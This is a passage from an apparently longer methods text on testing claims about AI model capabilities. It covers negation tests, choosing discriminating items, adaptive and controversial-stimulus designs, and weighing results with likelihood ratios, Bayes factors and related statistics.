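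A prediction about the shape of a curve says how the result will change as something else varies, such as the size of the model. Suppose the questions have two options, and adding "not" makes the other option correct. Let *a* be the model's accuracy on the plain questions and *u* the share of questions on which it applies the negation. When it applies the negation, it is right if it knew the plain answer. When it doesn't, it is right only if it had the plain answer wrong. Its accuracy on the negated questions is therefore

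*ua* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *a*).

If the model always ignores "not", *u* is 0, and accuracy on negated questions falls from 40% to 10% as accuracy on plain ones rises from 60% to 90%. If it always applies the negation, the two accuracies are equal and rise together. Accuracy on negated questions can also follow a U-shaped curve. For example, four models of increasing size might answer 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of plain questions correctly, and apply the negation 0%, 10%, 50% and 95% of the time. They would then score 40%, 34%, 50% and 86% on the negated questions.

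Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, found falling, rising and U-shaped curves among models of GPT-3's generation. Three of the four model families got worse with size when simply asked the questions, but all four got better with size when first shown worked examples with reasoning. Their explanation of the shapes is much the same as the one behind the formula. But if *u* can take any value, the formula can produce any of these shapes, so it rules out very little. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by measuring understanding of negation separately, using how well the models could tell plain questions from negated ones.

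Yoon and colleagues measured how often newer models repeat the plain answer as their confidence in it changes. If a model uses what it knows to exclude the plain answer, greater confidence in that answer should reduce repetition, or at least not increase it. If the model can only partly suppress the plain answer, it should repeat it more often when it is confident. Averaged over six open-source models, repetition rose with confidence.

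The most demanding form of prediction gives a probability for every item. In the invented example below, testers ask each plain question many times to measure how often the model gives the usual answer, then predict how often it will give that answer once they add "not". For the hypothesis of a limited push, they assume that "not" divides the odds of the usual answer by 20, a number they would have to estimate beforehand from other questions. The claim that the model excludes the usual answer allows for the model giving it by mistake 5% of the time.

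| How often the model gives the answer to the plain question | Prediction if it ignores "not" | Prediction if it has a limited push | Prediction if it excludes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 3% | 5% |
| 95% | 95% | 49% | 5% |
| 99% | 99% | 83% | 5% |

Testers can use a full set of such probabilities to calculate the expected accuracy, where the repeated answers should fall, and how those answers should vary with confidence. They can't work out the probabilities from the accuracy alone, because many different sets of probabilities give the same accuracy.

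The ranking of the five forms is only rough. "Repetition will rise with confidence" is a prediction about a curve, but it rules out no more than any other prediction of direction. "The model will say 'Paris' in at least 80% of its wrong answers" is a prediction about errors, and it is much easier to refute.

### The assumptions inside a score

The point that Jo and Wilson make about benchmark scores, that they are inferences from a theory of capability, applies even to a simple accuracy. Evaluators seldom state which theory they are using. Jo and Wilson compare several from the testing of people:

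- Classical test theory treats a score as a true score plus random error. Evaluators who report a simple average implicitly use it, and so treat all questions as equally informative.
- Item response theory gives each question a difficulty and each test-taker an ability. Two models with the same accuracy can have different abilities if they succeed on different questions.
- Cognitive diagnostic models list the skills that each question needs. A test-taker with all of them may still slip, and one without them may guess correctly.
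- Bayesian network skill models also allow some skills to depend on others.

The choice matters for negation. Answering "What is not the capital of Spain?" requires knowing some geography and being able to handle "not", so a model's average score on such questions doesn't show which of the two it lacks. Yoon and colleagues avoided much of this problem by counting only the questions that the model had answered correctly without the "not".

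Jo and Wilson applied all four theories to seven small open-weight models on eight tasks, using 20 rewordings of each question, to show that the choice of theory affects results. Classical test theory and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one Qwen model, with the same accuracy on two tasks, got a lower ability estimate on sarcasm detection, which had the easier questions. The Bayesian network gave markedly higher estimates of social reasoning than the cognitive diagnostic model did from the same answers. In the diagnostic model, poor scores at recommending films could only mean poor social reasoning, whereas the network also included world knowledge as a skill, which could account for some of the failures.

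A model's accuracy on the original wording also differed from its average over the rewordings by up to 15 percentage points. On questions about causation, a one-billion-parameter Gemma model beat a four-billion-parameter one on the original wording but lost to it on the rewordings. Jo and Wilson have to assume that the effects of wording cancel out over all the natural ways of asking a question. Without that assumption, ability is not identifiable, meaning that no amount of this kind of data could determine its value, because the wording might always explain a low score.

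They propose that evaluators publish an Evaluation Card with four entries:

1. What a higher score is supposed to mean.
2. Whether the tasks have an underlying structure, such as a set of separate skills.
3. Which influences, such as wording, settings and context, the evaluator averaged over or held fixed.
4. Whether the conclusions hold up under other plausible theories of capability.

Jo and Wilson consider the objection that benchmarks are engineering tools, which have to be quick and simple. They answer that quick benchmarks are legitimate, but that people reuse the results for broader claims, and that stating the assumptions need not slow anyone down. The card would be a good way to record many of the auxiliary assumptions, but it has no entry for a rival explanation of the score. The fourth entry comes closest, though two theories of capability can differ on how much social reasoning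 a model has even when both include the assumption that the questions test social reasoning.

### Asking whether a substitute would pass

*The Evaluation Trap* proposes a procedure for checking whether a test can tell a claimed capability from a simpler substitute. Before making this check, an evaluator specifies the capability, identifies the theoretical assumptions behind it, and derives what those assumptions require of the system and its surroundings. The test fails the check if a system without the required mechanism could pass it, or if the test can't single out a system that has the mechanism.

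The procedure's only worked example is an audit of a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for AI systems that learn autonomously. They suggested measuring how many attempts a system needs to learn a new task, compared with people, and how many hours of exposure it needs to learn a language as well as a child. According to the audit, a system could do well on both measures without learning from feedback in the way that some of the theories behind the proposal require. The recommended test is to interrupt the feedback between the system and its environment. If the system learns from that feedback, it should learn less well, but if it relies on earlier training, the interruption should make little difference.

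So far the audit has tested no system. A single author carried it out, so it provides no evidence for the paper's expectation that independent researchers would derive similar requirements. *The Evaluation Trap* says the procedure should be rejected if its criteria separate real capabilities from substitutes no better than standard benchmarks do. The procedure applies only to claims about mechanism. An evaluator could use it for the claim that a model excludes the plain answer by first retrieving it, but not for the claim that the model answers negated questions correctly.

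The last step, if taken literally, would rule out every fixed written test, because a system with a long enough list of stored answers could pass any of them. The step becomes manageable when evaluators name the substitute, state its limits, and ask whether it would pass.

### Who writes the rival's prediction

The main difficulty with all of these procedures is that a theory stated in words often implies no number. The 80% and 40% in the earlier word-problem example were easy to supply because the example was invented. The claim "the model understands negation" implies no particular error rate. Zhou and colleagues conclude from their results that the models can process negation, but that other parts of the network, which favour familiar associations, then override it. Somebody else could conclude from the same accuracy of about 50% that the models don't understand negation. The disagreement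 would be about how accurate a model that understands negation should be.

Whoever supplies a number missing from the opposing hypothesis may weaken that hypothesis, perhaps without noticing. Hasan and colleagues write that a genuine reasoner would give the same answer however the question was worded. A defender of the models might reject that standard, since people who can reason also make mistakes when a question is awkwardly worded. Defenders can be unfair too, if they test their claim only against the hypothesis that models ignore "not". This commits the critics to predicting no consistent shift. That prediction is easy to refute, and refuting it leaves most of the critics' doubts unanswered.

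It helps to use rival hypotheses that already have supporters. Zhou and colleagues did this when they asked how models get negation right. Suppose a model has to name an animal that is not an amphibian. Under the suppression hypothesis, it promotes words for animals and then pushes down the amphibians. Under the construction hypothesis, it builds a representation of "not an amphibian", which promotes the right answers directly. Earlier studies of the internals of language models favoured suppression, while work in neuroscience favoured construction. In the two models they examined most closely, Zhou and colleagues found both mechanisms, with construction playing the larger part. Neither hypothesis had specified how large a part the other mechanism could play, so the dispute became one about proportions, as with Chamberlin's lake basins.

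Preregistration guards against changing a prediction once the results are known. Researchers deposit a dated record of their hypotheses, test items, scoring rules and planned analysis before they collect the data, which also makes it harder to try several analyses and report the best one. But preregistration can't make a prediction fair, because a researcher can preregister a caricature of the opposing view. Cheating is also easier with AI models than with human subjects, since an evaluator can run a model privately in a few minutes and then register a "prediction". Researchers could prevent this by registering predictions about a model before its developer releases it.

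Adversarial collaboration guards against caricaturing the rival hypothesis. Scientists who disagree design a decisive test together, and each side can write its own prediction. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026) cites examples that include disputes over loss aversion and over theories of consciousness. Each side still has a reason to make a vague prediction, because vague predictions are hard to get wrong, so it is worth asking both sides for numbers.

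Language models have begun to assist in such collaborations. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, used them to organise information, structure the debate and suggest experiments in a dispute about whether people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026) goes further, describing a system in which language-model agents argue for the competing theories. Each theory has at least one computer model that expresses it in numbers. The system finds where the computer models disagree, and the agents propose experiments to test those differences and register their predictions before seeing the results. They may revise their auxiliary claims afterwards.

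This is one way to get numbers from a verbal theory, but another program currently writes the computer models, and the theory's human supporters might not recognise their view in them. The trial also used data simulated from known models of human cognition, so it tests only whether the procedure can recover an answer the researchers already had.

Both projects concern human minds. Published collaborations in which a defender and a critic of an AI capability claim each wrote a prediction seem to be rare, although one about negation would be cheap to run. The defender and the critic could agree on a few hundred new questions, and each could submit a probability that the model will repeat the plain answer for every question.

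## Choosing test items on which the hypotheses disagree

Once each side has written down a probability for every question, a tester can identify the questions worth asking. Many benchmark questions don't help distinguish the hypotheses because both predict much the same result, just as both explanations of Clever Hans predicted success when the questioner knew the answer.

*Controversial Stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) explains why ordinary test sets so often fail to separate rival hypotheses about trained networks. Two image classifiers that both score highly on a test set must agree on most of it. If each is right 95% of the time, for example, they give the same answer on at least 90% of the images. They can still work quite differently. Owners tend to photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras, so a network could learn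 to tell pets from wild animals by traces that the camera leaves in the picture. It would do well on test images from the same sources. A tester would need something like a phone snapshot of a wolf to expose it. Such a picture would be a discriminating item, a test item on which the competing hypotheses predict clearly different results.

### What one item is worth

In the word-problem example, a model that computes its answers gets 80% of the changed-number problems right, and a model that recalls published answers gets 40%. A correct answer is twice as probable if the model computes as if it recalls, and a wrong answer is a third as probable (20% against 60%). These two values, 2 and 1/3, are likelihood ratios, meaning the probability of a result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. The section on weighing results explains how to use them as evidence, but a tester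 can also use them in advance to estimate how well an item is likely to distinguish the hypotheses.

Statisticians usually take the logarithm of the ratio, because the logarithms for independent items can be added. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A correct answer contributes ln 2, or 0.693 nats, in favour of computing, and a wrong one contributes ln ⅓, or −1.099. If the model computes, it is right 80% of the time, so the average contribution is 0.8 × 0.693 − 0.2 × 1.099, or about 0.335 nats per item.

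For any item scored right or wrong, let *p* be the chance of success under the hypothesis that is true and *q* the chance under its rival. The expected log likelihood ratio is

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions. It is zero when *p* and *q* are equal and positive otherwise. *Robust discrimination designs* (Wiens, 2009) shows that, in large samples, choosing the measurements with the highest total divergence gives the standard test between two sharp hypotheses its best chance of rejecting the false one.

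Suppose the tester also has the original problems with their published numbers. A model that computes its answers might get 90% of these right, because the numbers are rounder, and a model that recalls its answers might get 95%.

| Item | Prediction if it computes | Prediction if it recalls | Nats per item if it does compute | Nats per item if it does recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed numbers | 80% | 40% | 0.335 | 0.382 |
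| Published original | 90% | 95% | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| Very easy problem | 99% | 99% | 0 | 0 |

If the model computes its answers, one changed problem provides about as much evidence as sixteen published ones. A tester would need roughly 14 changed problems or 220 published ones to make the data 99 times as probable under the true hypothesis as under the rival. Published problems would be cheaper overall only if writing a changed problem cost more than sixteen times as much as using a published one, which is very unlikely for word problems.

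How well an item separates two hypotheses depends on where their predictions lie as well as on the gap between them. Predictions of 50% and 60% are ten points apart, and an item gives about 0.02 nats of evidence on average if the 50% hypothesis is true. Predictions of 90% and 99% are nine points apart, but an item gives about 0.14 nats on average if the 90% hypothesis is true, because failures are ten times as common under that hypothesis. Near-certain predictions are therefore attractive, but they are vulnerable to mistakes in the answer key. A couple of items with wrong answers in the key would produce failures that look like strong evidence against the 99% hypothesis.

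An item's value also depends on which hypotheses the tester wants to separate. In the earlier negation example, the model gave the usual answer to one plain question only 40% of the time. When testers add "not", the model should repeat that answer 5% of the time if it excludes the answer, and 3% of the time if it has only a limited push away from it. The question therefore provides only about 0.005 nats of evidence for telling those two hypotheses apart. A question to which the model gives the usual answer 95% of the time provides about a hundred times as much, because the two predictions are 5% and 49%. The first question is more useful for testing the hypothesis that the model ignores "not", which predicts 40%. If the model has a limited push, the question provides nearly 0.4 nats of evidence against that hypothesis.

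### Designing a test when a hypothesis has open numbers

These calculations need a prediction from each side for every item. A composite hypothesis doesn't supply one, because it can adjust to the data. In 1975 the statisticians Atkinson and Fedorov proposed a way to choose measurements in this situation, called T-optimality. It assumes that one hypothesis is true and fixes its predictions. For any proposed set of items, the tester finds the version of the rival that comes closest to those predictions, and then chooses the set on which even this version misses by the most. In symbols, if *f*(*x*) is the fixed prediction for item *x*, and *g*(*x*, *b*) is the rival's prediction with its open numbers set to *b*, the tester maximises

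the minimum over *b* of the average of (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*, *b*))².

In an invented example, one hypothesis is that a model's accuracy at multiplication falls in a straight line from 90% with two-digit numbers to 50% with six-digit numbers. The rival is that accuracy is the same at every length, but it does not specify what that accuracy is. If the tester uses only six-digit problems, where the first hypothesis predicts the largest drop, the rival fits that prediction perfectly with an accuracy of 50%. If half the problems have two digits and half have six, the rival's best fit is 70%, which is 20 points off at each length and gives an average squared error of 400. Spreading the problems evenly over the five lengths halves this to 200, because 70% matches the first hypothesis's prediction for four-digit problems and is only 10 points off for three-digit and five-digit problems.

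The same reasoning applies to two theories, described in a later section, of how AI agents fail on long tasks. The success rates they predict differ mainly on very short and very long tasks.

Harman and Müller (2017) point out in *A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination* that T-optimality treats the two models unequally, since it fixes only one of them. In the multiplication case, swapping the roles would make the method useless, because a straight line with a free slope can be flat and so match "length makes no difference" perfectly on any set of problems. The best set of problems also depends on the numbers assumed for the fixed hypothesis, a weakness that *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013) tries to reduce. For right-or-wrong items, later statisticians replaced the squared miss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

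Wiens's more basic worry is that all of these methods assume one of the two models is right. For example, a test with only two-digit and six-digit problems cannot show that accuracy collapses at four digits and then recovers. His own designs allow for both models being somewhat wrong. In one example, he compares two similar curves using 20 measurements. If both curves are exactly right and their parameters are known, the best plan is to take all 20 measurements at the single point where the curves differ most. One of his more cautious plans spreads them over ten points, but this makes the test less decisive if the original models were right.

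### Letting the results choose the next item

A tester need not choose every item in advance. Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, had in mind researchers with several possible mechanisms for one phenomenon, each with its own mathematical model. Their method chooses experiments one at a time:

1. Give each hypothesis a probability. These might be equal to begin with.
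2. For each available item, work out how much its result should reduce the uncertainty about which hypothesis is true.
3. Run the item with the largest expected reduction.
4. Update the probabilities in light of the result and return to the second step.

Entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, measures uncertainty, where each *p* is the probability of one hypothesis. It is highest when all the hypotheses are equally probable and zero when one is certain. *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria* (Meeter, Pirie and Blot, 1968) explains that Box and Hill maximised an upper bound on the reduction in entropy because the exact reduction was hard to calculate. Computers have made it easier to calculate in simple cases, and researchers now call it the expected information gain, as in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026). If computing and recalling start out equally probable, the entropy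 is 0.69 nats. A changed-number problem should reduce it by 0.086 nats and a published problem by 0.005 nats.

Meeter and colleagues simulated a simple case to see how much testing adaptive choice saves. In a set of coins, one lands heads 45% of the time and the rest land heads half the time. The experimenter has to find the odd coin and stops when one coin's likelihood is 99 times the next highest. They compared the adaptive method, which in this case tosses whichever coin currently looks most likely to be the odd one, with choosing a coin at random for each toss.

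| Number of coins | Average tosses, adaptive | Average tosses, random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,518 | 2,695 |
| 6 | 2,713 | 8,896 |
| 12 | 6,060 | 24,206 |

Neither method picked the wrong coin in any run. The saving in tosses grows with the number of hypotheses, because random choice uses more and more tosses on coins that earlier results have nearly ruled out.

With only two sharp hypotheses, choosing items adaptively may help very little. Meeter and colleagues note that Box and Hill's measure then ranks experiments in the same order whatever the current odds on the hypotheses. A tester comparing "80%" with "40%" can therefore pick the best items at the start. Adapting becomes useful when there are several rivals or when a hypothesis has unknown parameters that early results can help estimate. For example, a tester may need to know roughly where an agent starts failing before choosing the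 most informative task length. Adapting can go wrong early on if a few unlucky results favour the wrong hypothesis and the method then chooses items suited to that hypothesis. Starting with a varied batch of items reduces this risk.

### Making images that two models see differently

Both kinds of design choose from a list of possible measurements. If the hypotheses are computer programs, a tester can also search for inputs, or make new ones, that drive the programs apart. Zhou Wang and Eero Simoncelli proposed a method of this kind in 2008 under the name maximum differentiation competition. It compares two models of something people perceive, such as how good an image looks:

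1. Start with an image and record both models' scores for it.
2. Alter the image to raise the first model's score as far as possible without changing the second's, and make another version that lowers it as far as possible.
3. Do the same with the models' roles reversed.
4. Show people the resulting pairs.

The second step produces two images that one model rates as equally good and the other rates as very different in quality. If people see a large difference in quality, their judgments contradict the first model.

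Golan and colleagues extended the idea from scores to categories, and from altering existing images to creating them from nothing. They call the results controversial stimuli. To make one, they take two image classifiers and two categories, say the digits 7 and 3, and proceed as follows:

1. Start with random noise.
2. Calculate four numbers: the probability that the first network gives to a 7 being present, its probability that no 3 is present, and the second network's probabilities that a 3 is present and that no 7 is.
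3. Take the smallest of the four as the image's controversiality score. It is high only if the first network sees a 7 and no 3 while the second sees a 3 and no 7.
4. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeat until it stops rising.
5. Keep the image if its score is at least 0.75.

They would have preferred to choose images by expected information gain, but found this too difficult for large networks without strong assumptions. The simpler score still guarantees that at least one network, and possibly both, is wrong about any image that passes, whatever people see in it.

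In the first experiment, Golan and colleagues compared nine networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They showed 30 people 720 controversial images (20 for each pair of networks) and 100 ordinary test images. For each image, people rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present. The researchers measured how closely each network's probabilities correlated with each person's ratings.

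Most of the networks had learned only to attach labels to images. Controversial images made for two of these networks usually looked like meaningless patterns to people, which was evidence against both networks. The best predictor of people's ratings was a network that learns what images of each digit look like and picks the digit that best accounts for the image. A second experiment used seven networks trained on small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, and 60 people split into two groups that saw different controversial images. The results from the two groups were almost identical. In this experiment, the network that best predicted people's ratings combined labelling with a model of what images look like.

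Golan and colleagues suggest that people may recognise objects partly by modelling how images arise. Their results fit this idea but don't establish it. Neither of the winning networks reached the noise ceiling, an estimate of how well any model could predict one person's answers given that people differ. The networks also differed in more than one way, so some other feature might explain the winners' advantage.

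### Sentences that divide language models

*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to nine language models. The simplest counted how often one word follows another, and the most advanced included GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The researchers showed 100 native English speakers pairs of eight-word sentences and asked which sentence in each pair they would be more likely to come across. Each model chose the sentence to which it assigned the higher probability.

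On sentence pairs drawn at random from Reddit comments, the models did not differ significantly in how well they predicted people's choices. Even the table of word pairs did quite well. The researchers then searched the comments for pairs on which two models disagreed. One pair was "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand" and "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him". GPT-2 rated the second sentence far more probable, while ELECTRA rated the first far more probable. All ten people who saw the pair chose the first. On pairs of this kind, GPT-2 still predicted people's choices significantly better than every other model except RoBERTa, and six of the nine models fell significantly below the noise ceiling.

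The researchers also created new controversial sentences by replacing words one at a time. These separated the models further and pushed the three weakest far below the 50% expected from guessing. They also exposed a fault in GPT-2, the best model, that random pairs would hardly have revealed. Starting from a real sentence, the researchers could produce an odd one to which GPT-2 assigned at least as high a probability, though people consistently preferred the original.

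### When the AI system is what needs explaining

In these experiments the networks are hypotheses about people, and people's answers are the data. In a test of a capability claim, the hypotheses are instead about an AI system, and the data are its answers. People's judgements matter only if the scoring needs them.

A tester can still search for discriminating items automatically, but must first turn each hypothesis into a procedure that makes predictions. For the word problems, one small program could solve each problem, and another could find the most similar published problem and return its answer. The tester would generate thousands of variants and keep those on which the two programs disagree and both answers appear among the four options. On these items, the model's choice of wrong answer is also informative. Suppose a model that recalls would choose the published answer 45% of the time,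 the correct answer 40% of the time and one of the other two options 15% of the time, while a model that computes would be right 80% of the time and choose each of the three wrong options equally often. If the model computes, recording which option it chooses, rather than only whether it is correct, raises the value of an item from 0.335 to 0.41 nats.

The choice of test items has to depend on the hypotheses, not on the tested system's answers. If a tester tries many problems on the model and keeps only the ones it fails, the results will seem to support the hypothesis that the model recalls answers, even if it computes them and occasionally makes mistakes.

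Researchers have also used maximum differentiation to rank language models, which is a different task from explaining how one works. In *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024) generated 30,000 instructions in each of four areas, such as mathematics and writing. For each pair among eight models, they selected the ten instructions on which the models' answers were least similar and asked people which answer was better, so they needed only 280 comparisons per area. They penalised instructions that resembled ones already chosen, because without the penalty four of the ten writing tasks in one set were about poetry.

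In mathematics, the ranking of seven models could be checked against their accuracy on the full GSM8K test of school problems. The selected instructions ranked the models in the same order as the full test, except that the two weakest swapped places. The same number of random instructions put the second-best model fifth. This is only one comparison, and dissimilar answers are a rough guide to a difference in quality, since two good stories may have nothing in common. A model's rank also doesn't show whether it computes its answers or recalls them.

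### The objection that chosen items are unrepresentative

Items chosen because the hypotheses disagree on them are unusual by design, so a critic can fairly object that a model's score on them is weak evidence of how it will do in ordinary use.

Reward models are programs that rate answers, and developers use them to train language models towards what people prefer. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared ten of them in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*. For each pair of reward models, they selected the ten pairs of answers on which the two models' preferences differed most, and had a language model decide which answer in each pair was better. This took 450 judgements, where judging every pair of answers would have taken 10,000. Rankings based on the selected answers were also much more stable over repeated runs than rankings based on random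 ones.

The best reward model agreed with the judge 91.6% of the time and the worst 24.9%. When two reward models prefer opposite answers, the judge can agree with only one of them, so the average rate of agreement has to be close to 50% however good the models are. The ten rates average 49.9%. A rate of 24.9% therefore doesn't mean that the worst model is usually wrong.

The worst of the ten also did markedly better on RewardBench 2, an established benchmark. Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overestimate how robust such programs are. That is possible, but a program that is excellent on ordinary answers and poor on a few contentious ones would show the same pattern. Similarly, in the image experiments, the network that best predicted people's ratings of digits overall was worse than the simple labelling networks on ordinary test images.

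The objection therefore holds against anyone who reports such a score as a success rate, but it is weaker when the aim is to decide between explanations. Suppose that 90% of a user's word problems resemble published ones and 10% are new. With the predictions from the table, a model that computes would get 89% right and a model that recalls would get 89.5%. These rates are almost the same, so a random sample of the user's problems would give a good estimate of success but would not show which explanation is right. If the user later moves to entirely new problems, the first model will get 80% right and the second 40%. The user could predict this difference from a test on changed problems, but not from the earlier success rate.

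A harder version of the objection is that strange items might make a system work in a way that it ordinarily doesn't. The sentence experimenters raise this possibility about people, who may judge two odd sentences by a different process from the one they use for normal ones. A model might also recall the answer to a familiar problem and calculate only when the numbers look unfamiliar. A test of changed problems would then show that the model can calculate, but not that it usually does. A tester who generalizes from such a test is making the auxiliary assumption that the same process produces the answers to familiar and changed problems, and should check it on items that are only slightly unusual.

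It also helps to look for disagreement among real items before inventing new ones. The researchers could tell the language models apart using ordinary Reddit sentences, once they searched for pairs on which the models disagreed. To estimate how often a system succeeds in use, the tester still needs a second set of items, drawn at random from users' problems. If the tester chose only the items on which the hypotheses disagree most, reweighting them can't replace this random sample, because the other items had no chance of being selected.

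## Weighing the result and deciding when to stop

Suppose the model in the word-problem example gets 30 of the 40 changed-number problems right. A model that computes its answers should get about 32, and a model that recalls published answers about 16, so the result plainly favours computing. Testers can use the likelihood ratio to choose items in advance, and also to measure how strongly the model's actual answers favour one hypothesis over the other.

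### The likelihood ratio

For computing over recall, each correct answer has a ratio of 2 and each wrong one a ratio of 1/3. If the items are independent, the tester can multiply these ratios together. For 30 right and 10 wrong, the result is

2³⁰ / 3¹⁰ ≈ 18,000,

so these answers are about 18,000 times as probable if the model computes as if it recalls. Other scores give these ratios:

| Score out of 40 | Likelihood ratio |
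|---|---|
| 16 | 4.3 million to 1 for recall |
| 20 | 3,300 to 1 for recall |
| 22 | 92 to 1 for recall |
| 24 | 2.6 to 1 for recall |
| 25 | 2.3 to 1 for computing |
| 30 | 18,000 to 1 for computing |
| 32 | 650,000 to 1 for computing |

Each extra correct answer multiplies the ratio by six, so few scores are ambiguous. Scores of 24 and 25 do little to separate the two hypotheses. A ratio near 1 can also mean that both hypotheses fit badly, a problem discussed in a later section.

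A score of 22 was high enough to reject recall at the 0.05 level in the earlier significance test, yet it favours recall over computing by 92 to 1. A model that recalls has about a 2% chance of scoring exactly 22, compared with about 0.02% for a model that computes. The significance test didn't take the second probability into account.

To choose between two sharp hypotheses, the tester first decides how often the test may wrongly reject one of them, say recall. In 1933, Neyman and Pearson proved what is now called the Neyman–Pearson lemma: no rule that keeps wrongful rejections at or below this rate detects computing more often than one that rejects recall when the likelihood ratio exceeds a certain cutoff. In the example, the tester might choose computing for scores of 25 or more and recall for anything lower. This rule makes the wrong choice about three times in 1,000, whichever hypothesis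 is true. No other rule based on the 40 right-or-wrong results could miss computing less often without wrongly rejecting recall more often.

The lemma doesn't determine where to put the cutoff. With a cutoff of 22, the tester would wrongly reject recall about 4% of the time and hardly ever miss computing. The lemma is about how often a rule goes wrong over many uses. The likelihood school of statisticians goes further and treats the ratio as a measure of how much evidence one result provides, but some other statisticians reject that step.

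### Prior odds and misleading ratios

A ratio of 18,000 to 1 doesn't mean that the odds on computing are 18,000 to 1. To get those odds, a tester has to multiply the ratio by the prior odds, which are the odds on the hypothesis before the test:

odds after the test = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Someone who thought computing and recalling equally likely would end with odds of 18,000 to 1 on computing. Someone who started at 1,000 to 1 against computing, perhaps because earlier similar models had all recalled, would end at 18 to 1 in favour, or about 95%. A critic who started at a million to one against would still think recall more likely, by 55 to 1. Testers can avoid arguing about prior odds by publishing the likelihood ratio and letting readers apply it to their own.

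Even without prior odds, a tester can limit how often the ratio misleads. If one of two sharp hypotheses is true, the probability of a ratio of *k* or more in favour of the false one is at most 1/*k*. Suppose the model recalls. Any set of answers with a ratio of at least 20 for computing is, by definition, at least 20 times as probable under computing as under recall. The probabilities of all such sets under computing can't add up to more than 1, so under recall they can't add up to more than 1/20. The real risk is often far lower. With 40 items, a model that recalls has about a 0.04% chance of producing a ratio of 20 or more for computing.

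The limit also holds for a tester who looks at the ratio after every item and can stop at any time. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) explains this with a betting game. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets against a hypothesis, item by item, at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. If it is true, the gambler can't profit on average by choosing when to stop, and has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. If the gambler bets against recall by following the predictions of "computes", the number of dollars they hold equals the likelihood ratio.

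Winning the bet is evidence against recall, but it supports the other hypothesis only if that hypothesis was a serious one. Chugg and colleagues give the example of researchers who showed that ordinary compression software, such as zip, could shrink the output of some standard random number generators. The number of bits saved is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio against randomness, so a large reduction is strong evidence that the bits aren't random. But nobody would conclude that the bits came from the strange probability distribution that zip implies. Similarly, a test could discredit recall even if nobody believes the alternative it uses.

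### Hypotheses that leave numbers open

"Computes" predicted exactly 80% in these calculations. Somebody who believes that the model computes may be willing to say only that its accuracy is high. A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio for such composite hypotheses. The tester gives each possible value of the open number a weight, called a prior distribution, and averages the probability of the data over those values. With 30 of 40 right and recall still fixed at 40%, the choice of weights makes a large difference:

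| Accuracy if the model computes | Bayes factor for computing over recall |
|---|---|
| Exactly 80% | 18,000 |
| Anywhere from 60% to 100%, equally likely | 10,000 |
| Anywhere from 0% to 100%, equally likely | 4,100 |
| Anywhere from 90% to 100%, equally likely | 75 |

Vagueness weakens the support for a hypothesis, because many of the accuracies it allows predict the data badly. The last hypothesis in the table is fairly precise but predicted a higher score. All four Bayes factors favour computing, so this dispute doesn't change which hypothesis wins, but with weaker data the weights can decide the winner. For example, if the model gets 20 right, the data favour recall over "any accuracy from 0% to 100%" by 2.3 to 1, but favour "anywhere from 40% to 60%" over recall by 1.8 to 1.

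Some statisticians consider this a serious fault, since two people can get different Bayes factors from the same answers. Subjective Bayesians accept the difference as a consequence of holding different hypotheses. Testers can reduce the problem by fixing the weights before they see the results and reporting the Bayes factor for several reasonable choices of weights. They can sometimes base the weights on earlier data. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) suggests using results from an older version of the model, or from the full-size version when testing a compressed one.

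Bayes factors can be hard to calculate for complicated hypotheses. A common shortcut is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. For each hypothesis, the tester finds the values of its open numbers that fit the data best and calculates

BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*,

where *k* is the number of open numbers, *n* the number of items and *L* the probability of the data at the best fit. The Bayes factor is then roughly *e* raised to half the difference in BIC. In the example, the best-fitting accuracy is 75%, which makes the data about 24,000 times as probable as recall does. One open number and 40 items mean dividing this by √40, which gives about 3,900. That is close to the 4,100 in the table for an accuracy that could be anything. BIC needs no stated weights, but only because its formula builds in vague ones, so it can't make use of what a tester knew beforehand.

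Cross-validation also avoids weights. The tester splits the items into, say, five groups, sets each hypothesis's open numbers using four of them, and records the probability each hypothesis then gives to the answers in the fifth. The tester repeats this until every group has been left out once, then favors the hypothesis with the highest total log probability. This measures which hypothesis predicts new items better, which isn't quite the same as which is true. When two hypotheses predict almost equally well, cross-validation tends to penalize the one with more open numbers less than BIC does.

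Sometimes one hypothesis contains the other, as the straight-line hypothesis about multiplication contains "length makes no difference". But neither "accuracy depends on the number of digits" nor "accuracy depends on the number of carries" contains the other. In 1989, the economist Quang Vuong published a test for such pairs. After fitting both hypotheses as closely as possible to the data, the tester takes each item and subtracts the log probability of the answer under one hypothesis from its log probability under the other. The tester then divides the average difference by its standard error to get a z-score, often after correcting for the number of free parameters. The null hypothesis is that both hypotheses are equally far from the truth, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

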